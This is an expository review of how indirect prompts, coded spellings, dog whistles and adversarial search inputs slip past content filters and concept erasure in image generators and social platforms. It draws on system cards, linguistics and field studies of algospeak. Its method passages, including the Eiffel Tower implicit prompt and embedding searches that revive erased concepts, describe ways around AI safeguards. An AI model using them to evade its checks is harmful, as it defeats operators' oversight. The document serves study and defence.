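# Coded and indirect requests as a way around concept-level safety filters

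## What concept-level filters block, and how a request can avoid naming its target

A concept-level filter tries to block an idea, whatever words someone uses to express it. Companies that run image generators, chatbots and social platforms use such filters against nudity, slurs, graphic violence, copyrighted characters and the likenesses of real people. But an idea can be expressed in many ways, so people who want a forbidden picture, or want to post something that moderators would remove, can alter the letters of a word, agree on a substitute for it, or describe the thing without naming it. Researchers have also written programs that search for inputs that get past the filters. Some developers have responded by trying to remove the idea from the model itself, a technique called concept erasure.

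Much of the research concerns text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, which turn a written request (the prompt) into a picture.

### Four places to put a safeguard

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied prompts that hint at a target without naming it. One prompt described an iron lattice tower in France, a symbol of Parisian romance and French engineering, and DALL-E 3 produced an image of the Eiffel Tower. The tower is a convenient test case because it is harmless. Suppose a company had to keep the tower out of its pictures.

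The simplest safeguard is a word list, which compares the characters of the prompt with entries such as "Eiffel Tower". A request that describes the landmark using the words "France", "iron", "lattice" and "tower" goes through because none of those words is an entry. Adding them to the list would block the request, but it would also block requests for pylons, radio masts or a French village.

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden, can do better because it reads the whole request. What it can catch depends on its training. If its training examples all named the tower, it may well pass the description. A large language model used as the filter will have been trained on thousands of texts about Paris and should identify the tower about as easily as a person would. But it sees only the text, so it still has to predict what the generator will draw.

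The company could also change the generator to erase the concept. An image model converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the embedding steers the picture as it forms. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write that the goal of erasure is for the model not to return an image typical of the erased concept when a prompt includes that concept. A prompt could include the tower by name or only by description. If the developers redirected only the embedding of the name, the description may still produce a picture of the tower. If they removed the model's ability to draw the tower, no wording will produce one. Neither change makes the model refuse the request, and when erasure succeeds, the user gets a picture of some other tower.

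Finally, a classifier can inspect the finished image, so the wording of the prompt no longer matters. Yang and colleagues scored their experiment this way. They asked GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, whether each picture showed the Eiffel Tower, and they added a human check because such models sometimes report objects that are not there. With this safeguard, the system has to make the picture before it can reject it. The classifier must also recognise the tower when it appears as a silhouette, a keyring or a smudge in the background.

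The word list and both classifiers are separate from the generator, so anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run the model without them. This is a major reason for acting inside the model, and Kim and Qi accordingly present erasure as an alternative to external filtering.

Commercial systems stack these layers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each one catches. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images from them, of which an automatic grader judged 685 to violate policy. The prompt check would have stopped 529 of the 685 (77.2%), the image check 598 (87.3%), and at least one of the two 658 (96.1%). The remaining 129 of those 658 passed the prompt check and were caught only by the image check. Some of these may have come from requests that described a target without naming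 it, but the card does not sort them by wording, so it is unclear how many.

The same card covers a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained this version to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, which adds a safeguard inside the model. The share of violating images fell from 22.0% to 6.7%, but the prompt check caught only 47.8% of those that remained, and the two checks together caught 87.5%. The prompt check probably missed so many because the model had already deflected the blatant requests, leaving those whose text looks innocent, though OpenAI does not offer this explanation. The share of all images that were forbidden and that no layer caught hardly changed, at 0.9% in the ordinary mode and 0.8% in the thinking mode.

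OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a monitor trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policy. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the main 2.5 model showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI designed and graded the tests in both cards itself, using prompts far more hostile than everyday traffic.

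### Four kinds of input

The inputs that get past such safeguards differ in who makes them and in whom they have to reach.

| Input | Who makes it | Who or what must understand it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded wording | Ordinary users, often by shared habit | The intended readers, or the model | The usual form of a term that the user thinks a filter blocks |
| Dog whistle | A speaker with two audiences | The in-group | The existence of a second message |
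| Indirect request | Anyone able to describe the target | A person or model with general knowledge | The target's name |
| Adversarial input | A search program and whoever runs it | The model alone | The target, often from human readers too |

Coded wording is a changed spelling, substitute word, emoji or symbol that stands for the term the user is avoiding. For example, a user might replace one letter of "Eiffel" with a digit. Such wording is called algospeak when people use it to get a post past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to other people. Users have to guess what the filter blocks, so they may avoid a word that no filter blocks.

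A dog whistle needs no altered spelling because its public meaning hides the coded one. *How Dogwhistles Work* (Henderson and McCready, 2018) defines it, in a definition that later work quotes, as an expression that sends one message to an out-group and at the same time a second, often taboo or inflammatory, message to an in-group. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which can mean a cocktail or disparage a multicultural and intellectual society. The paper attributes the high rate at which dog whistles evade moderation to their benign meaning. A filter that blocked "cosmopolitan" would also block mentions of the cocktail. Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) uses the term "overt code dogwhistle" for one that carries a clear coded message to people in the know.

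Dog whistles work mainly between people. If a travel club calls the Eiffel Tower "the antenna", a member who types that word into an image generator will get an antenna, unless the club's usage was in the training data.

An indirect request, such as the description of the tower, uses ordinary words in their ordinary senses. Yang and colleagues call this an implicit prompt and define it as one that gives relevant information about the target without stating its identity. Writing one requires no group membership, technical skill, or access beyond a text box.

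A search program finds adversarial inputs by trying candidates and keeping those that make the model produce what its developers meant to suppress. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a progression in these searches. Some look for alternative words or word fragments that bring the erased concept back. Others adjust an embedding directly until it stands in for the concept, and the most recent use no text and work from the visual side of the model. Kim and Qi classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model, which matters a great deal in judging the results. A search that succeeds with full access to the weights shows what the model can still draw, but not necessarily what a customer could get from it, because a customer can't type an embedding into a chat window.

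The categories overlap. Sasse and colleagues treat euphemism, a milder term in place of an offensive one, as a close relative of the dog whistle. A substitute word is also hardly a code once everyone has learned it. A word list has to be updated as words change in this way, so it will usually be out of date.

### Why speakers leave things unsaid

People were making indirect requests long before there were filters, and linguists have a fairly detailed account of how they work, beginning with the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, which the hearer has to work out. For example, one person asks how a friend is getting on at the bank, and another replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply does not state that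 the friend is dishonest, but the hearer infers it by assuming that the remark is relevant and asking what would make it so.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* comes very close to the tower. A speaker who remarks that the largest planet is a gas giant has, on Grice's strict use of "say", not said that Jupiter is one, but has implicated it. (Grice's term covers statements, so a request for a picture falls outside it on a technicality. The encyclopedia's entry counts such cases as similar in many important ways.)

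A speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding that they meant nothing of the kind, which is why they can deny it. An implicature also usually survives rewording, because it depends on what the speaker says rather than how they say it. Grice called this property nondetachability. It implies that teaching a filter to block one description of the tower achieves little, because a paraphrase points to the same tower.

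Grice also discussed a case close to coded wording, in which two adults talking in front of a child might be deliberately just obscure enough that they understand each other but the child does not. Coded wording on a social platform works similarly when other users understand it but the automated moderator misses its meaning.

None of this explains why anyone takes the trouble, given that indirect speech is longer and easier to misunderstand. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), answer with a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the officer. A corrupt officer would take the money and an honest one would make an arrest, and the driver cannot tell which of them is at the window. Let $q$ be the proportion of honest officers, $c_0$ the cost of the bribe, $c_1$ the cost of the ticket and $c_2$ the cost of an arrest, with $c_0 < c_1 < c_2$. Corrupt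 officers act on a hint once its directness passes a threshold $d_c$. Honest officers, who would have to prove the offence in court, act only above a higher threshold $d_h$. The driver's expected cost is then

- $c_1$ for a remark below $d_c$, which no officer treats as a bribe;
- $q c_1 + (1-q) c_0$ for a remark between the thresholds;
- $q c_2 + (1-q) c_0$ for a remark above $d_h$.

A veiled bribe is the cheapest choice on average whenever some officers are honest and others are corrupt. If half are honest, and a bribe costs 50, a ticket 200 and an arrest for bribery 2,000, then silence costs the driver 200, a hint averages 125 and a blunt offer averages 1,025. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker state more generally that speakers seek deniability when they are unsure whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic.

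The model applies to filters with one change. A driver meets one officer of unknown character, whereas a prompt has to pass the filter and then also reach the generator, so the proportion $q$ drops out and only the gap between the thresholds matters. An indirect request succeeds when it is clear enough for the generator to draw but not clear enough for the filter to block. If the thresholds are equal ($d_c = d_h$), hinting has no advantage. Suppression inside the generator can be understood as an attempt to make them equal by having the same system interpret the request and withhold the result.

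Dog whistles fit the scheme less well. In *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready argue that they primarily carry social meaning and should not be treated as standard Gricean implicatures. A better-informed classifier should catch more descriptions, since anyone who knows a little about France can work out which tower is meant. But general knowledge is not enough to catch a dog whistle, because the classifier has to know how a particular group currently talks.

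### Missed targets and false positives

Pinker and colleagues argue that an honest officer does not arrest every driver who hints at a bribe because some honest drivers make the same remarks innocently, and a false arrest can do serious harm. Filters face the same problem. Making a given filter stricter reduces the number of targets it misses but increases false positives, where it blocks harmless content.

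When forbidden requests are rare, tightening a filter blocks many more extra harmless requests than forbidden ones. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests seek a forbidden picture. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest misses 10 forbidden requests and blocks 999 harmless ones. A tighter filter that catches 98% and wrongly blocks 5% misses only 2 but blocks 4,995 harmless requests, about 500 more for each extra forbidden request it catches.

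OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) documents a trade of this kind. The company replayed thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to defeat its image safeguards. With blocking of prompts and outputs alone, 4.5% of results were unsafe and 5.9% of acceptable requests were wrongly refused. When the chat model could refuse as well, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Testers' conversations presumably contain many borderline requests, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be lower. Even a low rate would affect many requests, however. OpenAI says that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026), and wrongful refusals equal to 0.1% of that number would come to 3 million.

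Indirect requests make this trade-off worse because they share their vocabulary with harmless ones. A filter that reads only words must either let them through or refuse many harmless requests, such as those for a picture of a pylon. A safeguard inside the model might avoid this dilemma by accepting the words and withholding only the picture. Whether it does so depends on what the developers have removed. Xiang and colleagues ask whether a model that resists every textual attempt to revive a concept has lost the ability to draw it, or only the connection between the picture and certain words. The practical question is whether substitute spellings, detailed descriptions and prompts found by a search program each still work when the concept is suppressed inside the model.

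## Field studies of coded language on social platforms

Coded wording has left a larger public record than any other way around a concept-level filter, because people use it in posts that anyone can read. Much of it comes from TikTok, where users write "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "seggs" for "sex" because they believe the plain word would get a video removed or hidden. Researchers have interviewed these users, catalogued their coded terms and counted altered words across hundreds of thousands of videos. They have mostly had to work without seeing the filters, so it is much harder for them to show that coded wording gets past a filter than to show that people use it.

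### What creators told interviewers

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022. The researchers listed 70 well-known algospeak terms from news stories and social media posts, searched TikTok for each one, and contacted 198 creators whose videos used a term in its coded sense. The 19 who took part were between 19 and 32 years old, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had from 14,000 to 554,100 followers. Sixteen were white and about three-quarters were women.

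Most of the creators had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, such as those on bullying, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had removed videos, temporarily stopped some creators from posting and banned three creators' accounts. The creators said all of the offending videos were harmless. One queer creator had used an anti-gay slur in its reclaimed sense, and TikTok removed the videos as hate speech. Another, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok took one down for harassment because it contained the word "harassment". A third made videos about books and used an emoji when discussing murders in novels.

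These are complaints about false positives. The creators thought that the system matched words and ignored what the video was about, so they changed the words to correct its mistake. They also thought it was inconsistent. For example, a sex educator had an anatomical diagram removed while other people's explicit videos stayed up.

Five of the 19 also suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform hides a post from other users without telling its author. The usual sign is a drop in views, which a dull video can also cause. Three other participants raised roughly this objection, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Some creators said their audiences found the codes funny, but six felt that such benefits did not make up for the frustration of having to use them.

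These findings partly reflect how participants were recruited. Everyone in the sample had used algospeak in a video that was still online, and the interviewers left out videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, to protect themselves and the participants. The sample therefore excluded people who never used algospeak and people who used it to post content TikTok had good reason to remove. The claim that the removed videos were harmless rests on their creators' own accounts.

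### How the substitutions work

Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, liken TikTok's codes to an avoidance register, a special vocabulary for avoiding forbidden words. They describe creators altering sound, word structure, meaning, spelling and gesture. Kendra Calhoun gave harmless examples in a 2024 interview, the University of Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. A creator can respell "gay" as "ghey", or use the corn emoji to mean "porn" because the words rhyme. People discussing race have written "blank google doc" to avoid the word "white". "Seggs", which PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?* also discusses, replaces the voiceless consonants at the end of "sex" with voiced ones.

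A filter would need different information to undo each of these. A program that maps look-alike characters back to letters can reverse a digit or symbol in the middle of a word. Undoing a rhyme requires pronunciation data, and undoing the blank document requires information about the colour of paper and what the speaker is probably talking about. A gesture leaves nothing in the text, so *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) looks at how TikTok users manipulate several modes of communication, not only writing. The interviewed creators had arrived at a similar ranking by trial and error. Several thought that TikTok easily recognised a word with a digit in it, that a new word lasted longer, and that emoji or gestures were harder still to catch.

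However, codes that are harder for a filter to detect are also harder for the audience to understand. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, told journalism.co.uk in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flagged its videos on drug policy or extremism almost at once. Her team now alters spellings with symbols, numbers and asterisks, but avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to one language, culture or group. Pinker and colleagues described the same gap between two thresholds for the driver's hint, though here a large and varied audience replaces the corrupt officer. A broadcaster that has to be clear to everyone can use only the simplest codes, which are presumably the first that a filter learns to detect.

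Some coded words remain in use for reasons unrelated to filters. One creator spelled "lesbian" with a dollar sign, and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it aloud as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple posted the result, and other lesbian users began using the phrase to describe themselves. Calhoun and Fawcett found that the practice of altering words had spread to videos at little risk of moderation, where it serves as a joke, a social comment or a sign of political allegiance. An altered word in a post is therefore weak evidence that a filter blocks the word, and it does not prove that the poster believes one does.

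### Whose posts the codes protect

Calhoun argues that TikTok's moderation affects already marginalised people most. Many of the examples in her study with Fawcett came from creators who were Black, transgender or queer, and these groups expressed the most fear of suppression. She acknowledges that TikTok publishes no statistics that would settle the matter. The belief still has some basis. Klug and colleagues cite earlier research which found that TikTok had hidden posts by LGBTQ+ creators and limited the visibility of disabled and obese people who had broken no rule. Creators who know that history have more reason to be suspicious when an inoffensive video gets no views.

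Far-right extremists use the same devices. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe examined comments on one TikTok video, the *Daily Mail*'s clip of Elon Musk's speech and disputed gesture at President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The video drew 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into general praise for Musk, responses in other languages, "us versus them" remarks, and far-right code made of emoji, numbers and symbols. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly, which the researchers interpret as a way of welcoming newcomers into the group.

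The researchers chose the video for its high engagement, so it cannot show how common such codes are on TikTok. It is also unclear whether commenters used the codes mainly to get past moderation. The comments in German included direct references to Nazi Germany and Hitler that stayed up long enough for the researchers to record them. A direct reference does not necessarily break a rule, and TikTok may moderate German less closely than English. But if blunt comments stayed up in the same thread, the coded ones may have served mainly to show that the writer belonged to the group, as a dog whistle does.

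The two groups pose the same problem for whoever runs the filter. A moderator who learns what an emoji stands for knows what the post is about, but can't tell from that alone a sex educator from a pornographer, or a historian from a neo-Nazi. Several of the interviewed creators believed that TikTok had learned that "seggs" meant "sex" and then treated both words the same way, still without regard to context. If they were right, a filter that gets better at decoding produces more false positives unless it also gets better at judging the whole post.

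### Instagram's hashtag ban

It is disputed whether TikTok blocks particular words at all, but nobody doubts that Instagram restricted hashtags promoting eating disorders in 2012, which makes the Instagram case more useful to researchers. Users could still add a banned tag to a post, but searching for the tag no longer returned any results. Searches for other tags still worked, but users first saw a warning and links to sources of help.

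Stevie Chancellor led a Georgia Tech study of about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. All 17 moderated tags had acquired variant spellings, 672 in total, with as many as 107 for a single tag. Posts under the variants received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals, and they discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. Georgia Tech stated in its release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help – It Makes It Worse* (2016), that users' new words had driven up participation and support by as much as 30%.

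That is a causal claim, which the comparison behind it cannot establish. Chancellor's team compared posts carrying variants with posts carrying the original tags. To learn whether the ban made things worse, they would have had to compare the community after the ban with what it would have been without one. People who bother to learn a new spelling are probably more involved to begin with, and may have more like-minded followers. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, offered another explanation, that a search now turned up dozens of similar tags and so gave people more to look at. The ban would then be responsible, but the figures are consistent with both explanations.

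Timing also complicates the comparison of variants with originals, because variants became more common over time and later posts had a far larger pool of people who might like them. Instagram had roughly 30 million users in April 2012 and 300 million by the end of 2014. It never announced the exact date of the ban, which the researchers put at about 1 April 2012, and it released its first Android app on 3 April.

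Use of the banned tags fell after Instagram acted, according to Georgia Tech, and Chancellor said that people "pretty much stopped using" them. The ban had an immediate effect, since someone who typed in the best-known tag found nothing and a newcomer would have had to learn another spelling first. Counts of likes per post do not show whether fewer or more people found the material as a result, which is the question that matters for public health.

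A follow-up using the same data weakens the engagement result considerably. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, predicted the likes and comments on each post while controlling for who posted it, the date and the number of tags, in effect comparing the same person's posts with and without a variant. Using a variant was not significantly associated with either likes or comments. Posts with more heavily altered spellings did get slightly more likes, about 1% for each additional changed character, but no more comments. Much of the original 15 to 30% difference therefore probably reflects who used the variants, and when.

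The same paper contains the best evidence that the ban caused the respelling. Twitter had not restricted these tags, so for comparison Stewart and colleagues collected 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained an original tag or a variant. After the ban, the average share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram, while the 3.4-point change on Twitter was not statistically significant. A general fashion for odd spellings should have shown up on both platforms.

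Overall, 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets contained a variant, but this comparison between platforms is less reliable than the one over time. Instagram blocked searches for the banned tags, so Chancellor's team started from nine related tags that still worked and expanded the search from there. That search could easily miss posts that carried only a banned tag, which would inflate the share of Instagram posts with variants. The Twitter sample covers only three months before the ban.

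Some of the variants were probably not attempts at evasion. Of the three most common variants that differ from the original by a single character, two are ordinary words, a plural and an adjective, which people would have used even without a ban. Variants that differ by more than one character do suggest a response to the ban, but on Twitter they appeared in only 23 of the 608 tweets with a variant.

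### How the spellings drifted

Stewart and colleagues measured how much a spelling differed from the original using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one word into another. "Kolor" is at distance 2 from "colour" because "c" becomes "k" and "u" is dropped. Over the period after the ban, variants at distance 4 became much more frequent, while those at distance 1 became slightly less frequent.

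Members in their first ten weeks used more spelling variants than longer-standing members did, and altered the spelling more heavily. As they stayed on, they gradually returned to the standard spelling, while the next newcomers used even more altered forms. Members who went on to stay for at least ten weeks were also more likely to use variants than those who soon left. This pattern differs from the one linguists had found earlier in online beer forums, where members adopted the innovations current when they joined and then kept them.

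Stewart and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the pattern, which they cannot distinguish with their data. Newcomers may have been proving that they belonged, or each may have wanted a tag of their own. Or the apparent newcomers may have been returning users whose earlier accounts Instagram had closed, and who chose more disguised spellings to avoid losing their new ones. If so, experienced users were responding directly to enforcement, and the lesson for moderators is quite different than if new recruits were showing off.

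Edit distance is also only a rough guide to how well a code hides its meaning. Several of the most common variants at distances 3 and 4 are original tags with digits, underscores or repeated letters added. A person can read these at a glance, and a program could strip the additions without understanding the word. The variants worked because Instagram blocked only exact tags. The episode is a clear case of coded wording getting past a filter, but that filter was only a word list.

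### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) has the largest count of altered words. Zhao studied "movie recap" videos, in which a narrator retells a film over clips from it while captions repeat the narration. The narrator usually says the ordinary word, so comparing the captions with the audio reveals the altered ones. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the caption replaces the second character of the Chinese word for "elf" with the letter L, the first sound of that character.

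Zhao downloaded 200,913 such videos from 96 YouTube channels and extracted the captions with image-recognition software. Zhao then fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 20 further examples and used it to find altered words and suggest the original for each. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand, consulting the full caption or the video when the meaning was in doubt, and kept 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels had used at least one of these terms, but only 15% of the videos contained any.

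Creators almost always used the plain word, even in the topics where they altered words most. They altered words for killing 5.5% of the time, words for poison and drugs 4.3%, and words for weapons 3.5%. Zhao's counts for all the topics add up to about 90,000 altered occurrences out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. The practice is widespread among channels but affects a small share of their output, and a minority of channels account for much of it. Three channels in ten altered more than a tenth of the words in question.

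These figures are a lower bound on the channels' use of coded language, because Zhao counted only the replacement of Chinese characters with Latin letters. Creators also split words up, leave them out of the caption or substitute another expression, such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, and software cannot detect these reliably. Zhao also discarded abbreviations too short to identify with confidence, accepting some missed cases to avoid false ones. The lower bound does not apply to Chinese video in general, because Zhao chose film recaps for their abundance of captions, violence and sex. A sample of cooking or pet videos would probably have contained far fewer such replacements.

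Political names hardly appear in the list of altered terms. Zhao attributes this to creators avoiding political subjects altogether because they expect severe penalties. If so, coded wording is common where people expect moderate penalties, and a subject may lack codes either because people feel free to discuss it or because they are afraid to mention it.

To find out what creators might be worried about, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check a text for risky words before posting it. Zhao restored a random 5% of the captions to their original wording and ran both tools on them. Of the 171 words in this sample that creators had altered, at least one tool flagged 61 (35.7%). The 171 are presumably distinct words, since 5% of the captions should contain several thousand altered occurrences. The tools also flagged wording that creators had left alone, 947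 times for Cizhua and 3,116 times for Check51.

This test measures agreement between two sets of guesses about what the platforms object to, and finds little. It doesn't show whether the codes work, because the tools checked the restored text and are not the platforms' own filters. Zhao notes that the companies selling such tools also have a reason to flag too much, because a customer will blame them sooner for a missed word than for a needless warning.

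### The effect of advertisements

Zhao expected creators to be more careful when they had money at stake. Some of the videos contain an advertisement that the narrator reads out in the middle of the story. If creators alter words because they fear moderation, these sponsored videos should contain more altered words.

In Zhao's regression of 142,036 videos from 70 channels, the alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an embedded advertisement than in those without one. For the 189 words that creators altered most often, the rate was 3.11 points lower. Zhao describes the second figure as an increase in the text, but the coefficient in the regression table is negative. The regression gives each channel its own baseline and controls for caption length and the creator's followers and likes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Followers and likes made no significant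 difference.

The average hides movement in both directions, which appears when Zhao compares sponsored videos with others that the same channels posted on the same day:

| Topic of the word | Altered in sponsored videos | Altered in other videos posted that day |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Weapons | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Superlatives and rankings | 3.0% | 2.2% |

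China's advertising law plausibly explains the last row. It forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", authorities have penalised many online merchants under it, and Douyin warns sellers about such words. Creators seem to have been more careful with these words when they had something to sell. Zhao interprets the whole pattern as a strategic response, in which creators alter words more where platforms have issued explicit warnings and less elsewhere. Zhao cannot explain why creators became less careful with words about killing and weapons, though perhaps sponsors dislike garbled captions.

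Only 498 videos, a quarter of one percent of the total, had an embedded advertisement, and Zhao gives no significance tests for the individual topics. The increases for blood and superlatives are each under one percentage point. Zhao also found no significant change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement. The safest conclusion is that having more at stake did not generally make creators alter more words.

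### What the platforms say

Zhao's videos came from YouTube, but 73 of the 96 channels also operated on Douyin, usually with a much larger following there. Creators who make one version for both platforms tend to write it for the stricter one. Many of the altered captions on YouTube may therefore have been written to avoid Douyin's filters, and a researcher who used them to infer YouTube's rules could end up describing Douyin's instead.

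The codes that creators use on Douyin may not correspond to the platform's rules. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions on wording applied to e-commerce and not to ordinary users. Creators commonly replace "money" with a character meaning "rice", but Li called the need to do so a rumour, spread by unofficial guides that people believe without question. Douyin's representatives have also claimed that its systems can moderate sensitive words even in altered form. If both claims are true, creators do not need codes for permitted words and cannot rely on them to get forbidden words past moderation. Creators still kept using them, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust in the platform.

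Western companies have issued similar denials. In *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a BBC article that Kenya's *Star* republished, a YouTube spokesperson said that the company has no list of banned or restricted words and that its policies take account of context. Meta and TikTok also denied burying posts for the words in them. The BBC concluded that the truth is "more complicated".

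One reason to agree with the BBC is that Instagram, which Meta now owns, blocked searches for particular tags in 2012. Georgia Tech's release mentions other blocked words related to sex, racism and self-harm. Meta could reply that removing a tag from search is different from making a post harder to find because of its wording, or that its practice has since changed.

The denials and the creators' experience could also both be true. YouTube and Meta both have policies on "borderline" content, which *The need for greater transparency* describes as material that comes close to breaking the rules without doing so. A classifier can score posts for how close they come to breaking the rules without using a list of words. But if posts containing "suicide" tend to score higher, a creator who writes the word is penalized much as if it were on a list. Outsiders cannot check whether the platforms' classifiers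 behave like this.

Uncertainty about which words are penalised tends to sustain itself. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, notes that creators avoid whole areas of vocabulary "just in case". Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, raises the possibility that the penalty for the plain word is only a perception, which nobody is willing to test. A creator who always writes "unalive" never learns whether "kill" would have been penalised. Even a creator who thinks the rumour is probably false has reason to play safe, because using the altered word is only briefly embarrassing, while a hidden video might cost a week's income.

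### Moderation by language models

Automated moderation is no longer a temporary measure. In 2020, when many platforms were turning to automation at the start of the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the systems should be highly transparent. Its writers York and McSherry (2026) returned to the subject in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. The kind of automation is also changing. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using large language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them, but the announcement did not include figures on how well the models handle coded wording.

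Zhao's method is some evidence that language models can decode altered words. Given a handful of examples, a general-purpose model from 2024 recovered enough of the original words from captions to fill a dictionary of 2,067 terms. Zhao reviewed every entry but does not report how many of the model's proposals were wrong or how many altered words it missed, so the model's accuracy is unknown. Still, replacing a character with its initial is plainly no great obstacle to such a model, and current models are much more capable. TikTok was also restricting searches for some codes by 2022, without having announced it. When Klug and colleagues searched for their 70 terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the community guidelines or a helpline number.

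A language model could in principle also read the rest of the post before deciding, as the interviewed creators wanted. That would help the sex educator whatever spelling she used. It would help less with the far-right comments, which may be only an emoji or two long and give the model very little context.

### The missing comparison

The creators in the TikTok interviews said they had far less trouble once they started using codes, and one put the success rate at 90%. They could not know how the same videos would have fared in plain words. Over the same months, they may have changed their subjects, gained followers or learned to avoid other things that draw attention, and TikTok may have changed its filters.

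Platform data has a different gap because researchers collect only the posts that are still up. Suppose creators upload 100 videos with a plain word and 50 with a code, and the platform removes half of the plain ones and none of the coded ones. A researcher who arrives later finds 50 of each. The researcher would find the same if creators had uploaded 50 of each and the platform had removed nothing, even though the code fully protects videos in the first case and has no effect in the second. Researchers could tell the two cases apart with the platform's removal records or figures on how widely it showed each video, but those outside the platform seldom have either.

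An experiment would not need those records. Researchers could write pairs of posts that differ only in whether a word is plain or coded, randomly assign them to similar accounts, and record which posts the platform removes and how many people see the rest. They would need many accounts, because views vary enormously between videos for reasons unrelated to wording, and running that many artificial accounts would probably break the platform's terms. Laboratory tests avoid these problems by giving a classifier both versions of the same text, but it may be a classifier that no platform uses.

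## Tests of automated detectors on altered wording and dog whistles

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compared how Perspective API scored sentences containing dog whistles with how it scored plain versions of the same sentences. Perspective API is a Google service that rates text for toxicity, and prominent platforms have used it for content moderation.

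"From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns" presents a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, drawn from academic papers, journalism and community wikis. With plurals and other variants, the glossary lists over 1,000 forms. The paper also tests Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, on 7,665 sentences made by filling the gap in 237 hateful templates with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API consistently rated the sentences with dog whistles as far less toxic than those with group names or slurs. This was true of racist, antisemitic and transphobic dog whistles.

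The lower scores were correct in one sense, because Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and most readers miss a dog whistle. But a platform that uses the score to filter posts needs to know how the in-group will understand them.

Slurs, which have no innocent meaning, also scored lower on average than ordinary group names, particularly the antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some of them as names for groups of people. Some of the drop for dog whistles may therefore have come from unfamiliar vocabulary. If so, a classifier trained on more words would close part of the gap.

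### Recognising a listed term

Mendelsohn's team also asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, what the terms in the glossary meant. They tried 480 forms with 12 prompts each, and Mendelsohn read all 5,760 answers. When asked plainly, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning 8.5% of the time. This rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. For 80.3% of the dog whistles, at least one prompt elicited the covert meaning.

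GPT-3 had evidently learned many of these meanings in training but seldom produced them without a hint. A moderator can always define dog whistles in the prompt, but can point out that a particular word has a secret meaning only if they already know it does.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) removed the hint and put the terms into sentences. Of the 100 test sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a word from the glossary innocently and 25 contained no such word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral had to decide whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, name and define it. The models often detected that a sentence was hostile but identified the wrong word as the dog whistle. With a few solved examples in the prompt, Gemini correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 86.7% of the time, but it named the right term in only 75.5%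 of cases and defined it correctly in 73.5%.

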